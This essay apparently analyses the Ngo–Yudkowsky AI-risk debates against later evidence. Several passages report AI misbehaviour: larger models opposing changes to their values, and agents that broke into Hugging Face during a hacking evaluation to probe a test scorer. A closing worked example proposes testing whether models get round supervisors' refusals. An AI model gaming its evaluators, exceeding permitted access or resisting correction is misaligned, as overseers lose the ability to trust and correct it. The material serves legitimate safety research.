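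Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was an obvious precaution, but he thought it was not enough to make the AI safe, because traces of past events could remain in its internal state or data and let it get around the limit. He pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, had trained on about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and then handled about 4,000. After seeing that tenfold extension, he would not have been surprised by a hundredfold one, though Ngo would have been a little surprised.

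METR's figures can't show whether an AI that reasons well for hours will lose coherence over weeks. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The horizon is also based on how long the tasks would take a person. The model may finish them much faster, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that it could keep working for 16 hours.

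Even a sharp drop in success on longer tasks wouldn't show that Ngo had the right explanation. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, and completes half of 16-hour tasks. It would complete about 18% of 40-hour tasks and about 0.1% of 160-hour tasks, even if its memory were perfect. To find out whether it lacks the skill Ngo described, one would have to check whether mistakes become more frequent as the work goes on, and whether they involve forgetting the task.

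Ngo's idea also depended on what developers chose to do. If AIs become able to work for weeks because developers train them to, that would be consistent with his claim that such abilities need training, but it would contradict his hope that people would get useful scientific work from AIs before anyone gave them those abilities.

### Whether preferences become more consistent

Yudkowsky's one stated prediction about trained AIs was that those able to solve many novel problems would roughly multiply values by probabilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, and asked each model which it would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They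 repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and combined the answers.

Because the answers varied, they then fitted each outcome's utility as a bell curve with its own average and spread. The chance of choosing one outcome over another depends on the gap between the averages and on both spreads. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and each spread is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 92% of the time.

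Larger models fitted this description better, and their preferences formed fewer cycles of the kind that money pumps exploit. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the researchers found cycles less than 1% of the time.

They also asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The more capable the model, the closer its utilities for these lotteries were to the expected utilities. The same was true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when comparing an election result with the victories of particular candidates.

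Yudkowsky had predicted this result more than three years earlier. It is also compatible with Ngo's view, since an AI could state consistent preferences without pursuing them, but Ngo had not predicted it. The result therefore somewhat favors Yudkowsky's view.

But his prediction was about how AIs divide limited resources between conflicting plans, and most of these questions didn't involve a plan. A model could avoid cycles in its preferences by ranking the descriptions by how pleasant they sound. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggested that overlapping training data was a cause. Yudkowsky expects consistency to come from solving hard problems, but here it may come partly from learning which outcomes people usually write about with approval.

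The method also limits what the experiment can show about stability. If a model always answers "A", swapping the options makes it appear indifferent, even though its answers don't depend on the options at all. Larger models gave more decisive answers, so this can't explain the whole result. But an average preference can still be steady while single answers vary with the wording. The experiment also can't distinguish indifference from the gaps in preferences that Thornley had emphasised, because a model that must choose "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that it can't rank them.

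Another test asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This test is closer to Yudkowsky's prediction than the paired questions are, because the model has to come up with its own answer, although it still only has to say what it would do.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for instrumental values, where a model values something for what it leads to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two possible starts and two possible endings. One start might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starts should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. Yudkowsky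 would expect this from any system that plans, but Ngo would also expect it from a system that only understands consequences, so the result doesn't favour either of them.

The results on power are more awkward for Yudkowsky. The researchers scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and larger models tended to oppose coercive power more strongly. Models moderately favoured other kinds of power, regardless of size. If better planners value whatever helps them reach their goals, one might have expected support for both kinds to rise with size. Yudkowsky could reply that developers train models to sound harmless, and that a planner would have reason to sound harmless anyway. That is possible, but he would be choosing the explanation to fit the result, and he could not then count a stated wish for power as evidence for his view.

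Larger models gave less corrigible answers, as Yudkowsky had feared. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models opposed these changes more, especially when the preferences were strong. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that corrigibility runs against the way a powerful planner works, so he didn't devise this explanation to fit the results. But someone who hates cruelty would also dislike a future in which they enjoyed it, and might still accept correction from other people. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

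### Whether long attempts fail in the same way

Hägele and colleagues measured how consistent language models' errors are. In most of their experiments, they asked each model the same question at least 30 times. They divided its error into bias, which is the error in its average answer, and variance, which is the error that comes from answering differently each time. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose answers vary but average out to the right one.

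The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on scientific and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. Models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that take longer tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning or actions than usual were still more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often as the shorter ones.

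For software, the measure depends on which automatic tests a model's code passes. If a model passes a single test with probability *p*, its average error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance makes up a share *p* of the error. Three invented models, each facing two tests, show what this means:

| Pass rate on the first test | Pass rate on the second test | Average pass rate | Error-incoherence |
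|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The top two models succeed equally often, but only one fails predictably. Hägele and colleagues found this kind of difference between short and long attempts. The last model is the most reliable of the three but also the most "incoherent", because its few errors are unpredictable.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors on the hard questions. Their lower coherence there doesn't contradict Soares's claim that better plans are more consistent, because coherence here describes only the errors a model makes, not how consistently it succeeds.

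In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to copy an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. Yudkowsky fears an AI that pursues the wrong objective steadily, but this experiment couldn't easily produce one, since every training example pointed to the right objective.

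Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their main experiments. They believe their tasks involved little difference between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where the two do differ, the difference would cause most of the errors as models become more capable. They still conclude that the failures of advanced AIs will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

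RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's technical "incoherence" is easily confused with the ordinary meaning of the word. He also thought the paper's experiments couldn't justify conclusions about future alignment problems, and that opposite results couldn't have either. The first objection is right about goals. A chess player who opens differently in every game is still trying to win, and an AI could try many routes to one bad outcome. A model that repeats the same factual mistake has a bias but needn't have a goal.

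*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also finds the experiments insufficient for the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. One commenter on RobertM's post defended a looser sense of coherence, in which Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more capable. Like Wentworth's agent with enormous resources, an organisation can waste effort through internal conflict and still achieve more than it used to.

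The findings resemble the AI scientist that Ngo described in 2021 as a possibility, which worked well for a short time and then forgot its task. But Ngo was thinking of a failure during one long attempt, while Hägele and colleagues measured differences between attempts. Soares had also said beforehand that a language model's detailed plan for saving the world would include actions that undid one another, so he could expect erratic failures from systems he considered shallow. Neither predicted how the share of erratic failures would change with a model's size.

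Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, without changing the bias. This works for exam questions, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. If future systems find other ways to correct their errors, their failures could become more consistent, and the incoherent failures of today's models would be a poor guide to them.

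### The apparent aims of the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

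This looks more like agents pursuing an outcome than making unrelated errors. But the agents communicated with one another, so their shared aim does not count as 700 separate pieces of evidence. METR also had to infer the aim from what the agents did and wrote.

Yudkowsky would say that a system trained to get results will look for any way to get them, including influencing the people or machines that judge it. But both he and Ngo warned in 2021 that an AI might aim for good ratings, so the incident supports a point they shared.

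Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about how far such behaviour would extend. On Yudkowsky's view, agents that can circumvent a test have most of what they need to pursue larger aims against people's wishes. Ngo could answer that the agents cared about a score because training had rewarded scores, and that an interest in one test needn't become a lasting ambition. Neither had predicted such an incident, and both explanations fit it. The explanations could be distinguished if similar agents, given no score to earn and plenty of time, still worked towards an outcome nobody had asked for.

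## Ways of making such disagreements checkable

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to identify where their views led to different expectations, with mixed results. Others have since tried more formal methods.

### Stating positions first

Ngo's write-up of 25 September was close to the opening statement that Yudkowsky had wanted from each of them, and it led to one of the few recorded changes of mind. Ngo set out a rough scale of government effort, rising from the bans on chemical and biological weapons, through the Covid response and the Apollo programme, to the Second World War. He guessed that the US and China could stop any other country from leading in AI with about as much effort as the weapons bans had taken. Yudkowsky called this "wholly false" and thought it would take an effort closer to that of the First World War.

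Carl Shulman then pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on one maker of lithography machines, ASML. Yudkowsky wrote on 4 October that this had shifted his view somewhat, and that controlling AI chips might need cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second. To test the argument, he asked what would happen if aliens carried off much of ASML. Shulman thought the rest of the world would take between two and ten years to rebuild it, and Yudkowsky found that reasonable.

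This worked because Ngo had put his guess on a scale and Shulman knew the facts. It couldn't work where Yudkowsky declined to state a position. Ngo asked him how they could go on without publishing dangerous information. In a later conversation with Ngo about science, Yudkowsky said that publishing his theory of how AI gains its abilities would do the world a disservice if the theory was true, and that an argument based on it would be unsound if it was false.

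Cryptography could make such disagreements partly checkable. A person can write down predictions, run the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publish only the string. In practice nobody can recover the text from the string, but when the author releases the text years later, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. The author would have to announce how many such files exist and eventually open them all, since otherwise he could reveal only the ones that came true. Outsiders could then check the predictions, though they wouldn't see the reasoning behind them.

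### Paraphrases and new cases

During the same conversation, Soares proposed that Ngo paraphrase what he had just learned about Yudkowsky's model and that Yudkowsky "beep" wherever the paraphrase went wrong. They didn't try this, and Ngo wasn't sure he had learned much.

Soares had more success when he paraphrased a request from Ngo. Yudkowsky had argued that learning almost anything specific about general intelligence would move people in a predictable direction. Ngo answered that learning more about how humans diverged from chimpanzees had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. Soares told Yudkowsky he thought Ngo was asking for the claim to be either withdrawn or clarified. A minute later Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to make the abstract argument for exactly what Ngo cared about, partly because he didn't understand Ngo's model.

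A paraphrase can show within minutes that someone has misunderstood the other person's view. But someone can restate an argument correctly without being able to apply it, which is roughly what Ngo said had happened to him. To test whether he can apply it, Yudkowsky could privately write down whether his concept applies to each of 20 unfamiliar systems, and Ngo could then give his own answers. If half of Yudkowsky's answers are yes, a person who guesses will match 17 or more about one time in 800. A high score would show that Ngo had the concept and that it is definite enough to apply consistently. It wouldn't show that the concept describes AI correctly, since two people can apply a false theory in the same way.

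### Concrete cases

On 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that their discussion had become too general. Yudkowsky wanted to start from specific ideas and "shoot those down specifically", and Ngo gave this a thumbs-up.

The simplest way to be specific is to drop a disputed word. Ngo's write-up originally mentioned "oracle AGIs", and Yudkowsky asked what he meant, since people's definitions of the term usually made no sense to him. Ngo replaced the term with a description, "an AI trained only to answer questions". Yudkowsky said his objection still held, and asked which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without producing a dangerous system, which was a better question than whether oracles are agents.

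Ngo did the same for the Turing test, in which an AI tries to pass as human in conversation. Yudkowsky had said that an AI would pass an unrestricted version only after the world ended. Ngo suggested measuring the restriction by the skill of the judge, the skill of the people the AI imitates, and the hours the judge spends preparing. He asked Yudkowsky for the highest values at which an AI could plausibly pass before the world ended. Yudkowsky didn't answer in the published document. If he had given those three numbers, anyone could have checked his claim against later systems.

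Being concrete is harder for someone who thinks the details aren't known yet. When Soares offered to wield a "concreteness-hammer" while Ngo described how things might go well, Ngo hesitated, saying that nobody could have given a good picture of nuclear arms control before people knew how uranium enrichment worked. Yudkowsky answered, correctly, that complicated things don't become easier to control just because they have more parts, but this didn't remove Ngo's difficulty. Shah had a similar problem. He explained in the March 2022 question session that, because Yudkowsky wanted more concreteness, he had described a very inefficient version of a safety method instead of the one he would expect people to use.

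Soares also advised distilling specific disagreements before worrying about whether anyone could bet on them, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had found very hard. One such disagreement, at the end of the conversation about science, was over the history of neural networks. Ngo thought they had improved fairly continuously over many decades. Yudkowsky thought that big networks hadn't worked for a long time, until researchers found better algorithms. He said a smooth graph drawn afterwards wouldn't impress him unless someone at the time had used the trend to predict the right capabilities. He suggested separately asking two people who had been in the field then, to see whether their answers matched. This check is easy and sensible, but the answer would bear on how suddenly AI improves, not on whether strong planners are dangerous.

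### Labels on summaries

LessWrong lists the conversations at 198,846 words, so most people will know them through summaries. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's first log, Yudkowsky put his request for the wording "Eliezer replied that" at the top because similar requests further down hadn't worked.

That wording doesn't show how much depends on each argument, so a summariser could add a second line, marked as interpretation: "If this argument failed, I think he would be much less worried." Yudkowsky could then correct the line by saying how far his estimate would fall. Bensinger had something like this in mind in the question session, when he said he would rather have summaries built around the summariser's own conclusions and objections than impersonal ones.

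### Living inside the view

Ngo made a more ambitious proposal, which the commenter Vaniver quoted in the question session. Ngo no longer thought debate was the most productive way to engage with Yudkowsky's worldview, because debaters would probably run into the same differences over abstractions. He suggested that people instead "inhabit it deeply enough to rederive his conclusions". He hoped they would find new explanations that led to clearer cruxes, without necessarily accepting the worldview themselves.

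Vaniver wanted to know why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one connected picture of the world while others said things that were merely "not absurd". Vaniver called Yudkowsky's way of speaking talking from a "mainline", the course of events a person mostly expects. Shah objected that a good reasoner weighs many hypotheses, and talking about one mainline sounded to him like keeping only one. Wentworth defended a narrower use of mainlines. If you list several conditions that you expect the future to meet, one example that meets them all proves that they are consistent, even if the example is unlikely.

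This gives someone who holds the view one way to find a mistake in it. Yudkowsky expected the check to count mainly against optimists, because he thought any consistent story about underlying mechanisms would be less hopeful than a forecast that freely combined attractive features. Shah said he didn't understand why that should be true of every consistent story.

Shah's doubt rests on simple probability. Suppose you give a 50% chance that early AIs can do useful alignment research, and a 50% chance that they are too weak to deceive anyone. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If any AI that can do the research can also deceive, the chance is zero. If the AIs that can do the research are exactly the ones that can't deceive, it is 50%. Working out how the two abilities are related could therefore raise or lower the forecast, and someone who has adopted Yudkowsky's worldview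 will already have assumed an answer.

The proposal also has the weakness of the exercises that Yudkowsky couldn't supply. If someone fails to rederive a conclusion, others can always say that he didn't inhabit the view deeply enough. He would have to decide beforehand how long to try and what would count as failure. Better still, two people could inhabit the view separately and answer the same new questions before comparing notes. If their answers agreed, they would have predictions to test, but if not, the view would be too vague to support confident forecasts. Both should also spend as long inhabiting a rival view, since months of sympathetic study can make many theories look compelling.

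### An organised attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

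For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. Their main question was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in their summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these medians:

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
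| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, before | 25% | 0.10% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, after | 20% | 0.12% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

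The participants also looked for short-term cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

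An ideal crux would do far more. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 30% if some event happens by 2030 and 1% if it doesn't, but one thinks the event 80% likely and the other 5%. They now put the risk at about 24% and 2.5%, but in 2030 they will know whether the event happened and will agree completely. The FRI participants found no such crux, because they also disagreed about what the evidence would mean. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs that harmfully seek power. The researchers suggested that probably no single question would bring together people who disagree this much.

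The FRI study found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. This is the clearest evidence that people can pass a paraphrase test and still disagree. The sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The concerned group gave theoretical arguments more weight. Ngo had described much the same difference between himself and Yudkowsky. However, the FRI participants were forecasting catastrophe, not discussing whether planning ability carries over from one task to another, and a narrower question might have been more productive.

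The 5% is also uncertain because it depends on people's forecasts of how they would change their minds, and they may react differently when the evidence arrives. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. The researchers thought this was probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but no one will change their mind if everyone waits for their peers to do so first.

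*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the project's peer-reviewed account in *Risk Analysis*, presented it as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Researchers in other fields have been more satisfied with the method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. They said the work took more effort at the start than an ordinary collaboration, but that conflicts were generally minor and the results were high quality. Their projects most often ended with a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The sample includes only people who finished a project, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

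### Later attempts to convey the idea

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2022 chat with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. They began with the example of parents who punish a child for stealing. The child learns either "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". Alexander asked why an AI shouldn't learn the first lesson, as most children do.

Yudkowsky answered that children learn it because evolution has equipped them to. He compared this to animals growing thicker fur in cold weather, which they can do only because their species has the machinery to respond to cold. Alexander then asked whether an AI with the brain's structure and a child's experiences would turn out the same. Yudkowsky thought the answer was so obviously "no" that he first checked whether Alexander thought so too, but Alexander had expected "yes".

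Yudkowsky explained that evolution had spent millions of generations shaping a brain that then learns by its own methods. He estimated that the genome's instructions for wiring the brain take up about 7.5 megabytes. When Alexander reread this, he realized he had mixed up what evolution learns with what a child learns, because in AI a single training process does both jobs. Yudkowsky agreed that this would explain Alexander's confusion.

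This went better than the exchange about the cat because Alexander described his model in enough detail for both of them to see where it was wrong. But he had also offered a rival explanation that the correction didn't address. In that explanation, a five-year-old who tries to steal without getting caught always gets caught, so the child settles on "never steal" and doesn't revisit the rule later. Yudkowsky thought psychology had refuted this as an account of stealing, though he allowed that something similar could happen with an arbitrary rule about pressing buttons. Researchers could look for this effect in AI by training a weak model that always gets caught breaking a rule, making it more capable, and checking whether it still follows the rule.

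In a 2023 essay, Soares tied the idea to observable behaviour. He argued that an AI able to carry out long tasks will tend to "want" things in the behavioural sense that it keeps steering towards a target when something gets in its way. He and Yudkowsky made a similar argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This wording avoids the question of where in a cat the consequentialism is. It also makes part of the claim true almost by definition, since most long tasks include obstacles. Whether an AI will treat a person's refusal as one more obstacle is still an open question that researchers can test.

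### A worked example

In the first 2021 session Yudkowsky told Ngo what would contradict his model. He would be very surprised if problems that he considered searches for high-scoring actions turned out not to be. Nobody can observe that directly, so a test needs a smaller claim. This one is invented, and neither man has agreed to it:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Intuition | A system that gets round obstacles will also get round people. |
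| Defined claim | Among models trained only to finish long tasks, those that get round more broken tools and missing files also get round more refusals of permission. |
| Rival prediction | Getting round refusals is a separate habit, and it stays rare unless training rewards it. |
| Test | Take a weak model that overcomes 20% of ordinary obstacles and a strong one that overcomes 80%. Give each 200 projects in which a supervisor refuses a necessary step and a workaround exists. |
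| Result that should move the critic | The weak model gets round fewer than 10% of refusals and the strong one at least 40%. |
| Result that should move the defender | Both models get round fewer than 10%. |

The workarounds must be equally hard for both kinds of obstacle, and the models must understand that the supervisor has said no. As in the test of corrigibility, the models must not have been trained to obey, and they must be unable to tell that they are being tested. With 200 projects, a model whose true rate is 10% will usually score between 6% and 14%, so chance is unlikely to make one result look like the other.

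Each side should also say in advance how likely each result is if the claim is true and if its rival is. Suppose they agree on the figures below, and that the defender starts out 85% sure of the claim and the critic 25% sure:

| Strong model gets round | Likelihood if the claim is true | Likelihood if the rival is true | Defender moves from 85% to | Critic moves from 25% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
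| At least 40% of refusals | 70% | 15% | 96% | 61% |
| 10% to 40% | 20% | 25% | 82% | 21% |
| Fewer than 10% | 10% | 60% | 49% | 5% |

A clear result either way would change one person's mind a great deal, but the two would still disagree. The defender has to say before the test whether the strong model is capable enough for the claim to apply. If the result goes against him and he blames a side assumption, he should name that assumption and propose a second test, as Wentworth did for his bacteria.

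The middle result would barely change either person's view. On these figures, the defender expects it about 21% of the time and the critic about 24%. If they expected it most of the time, a different test would be better.
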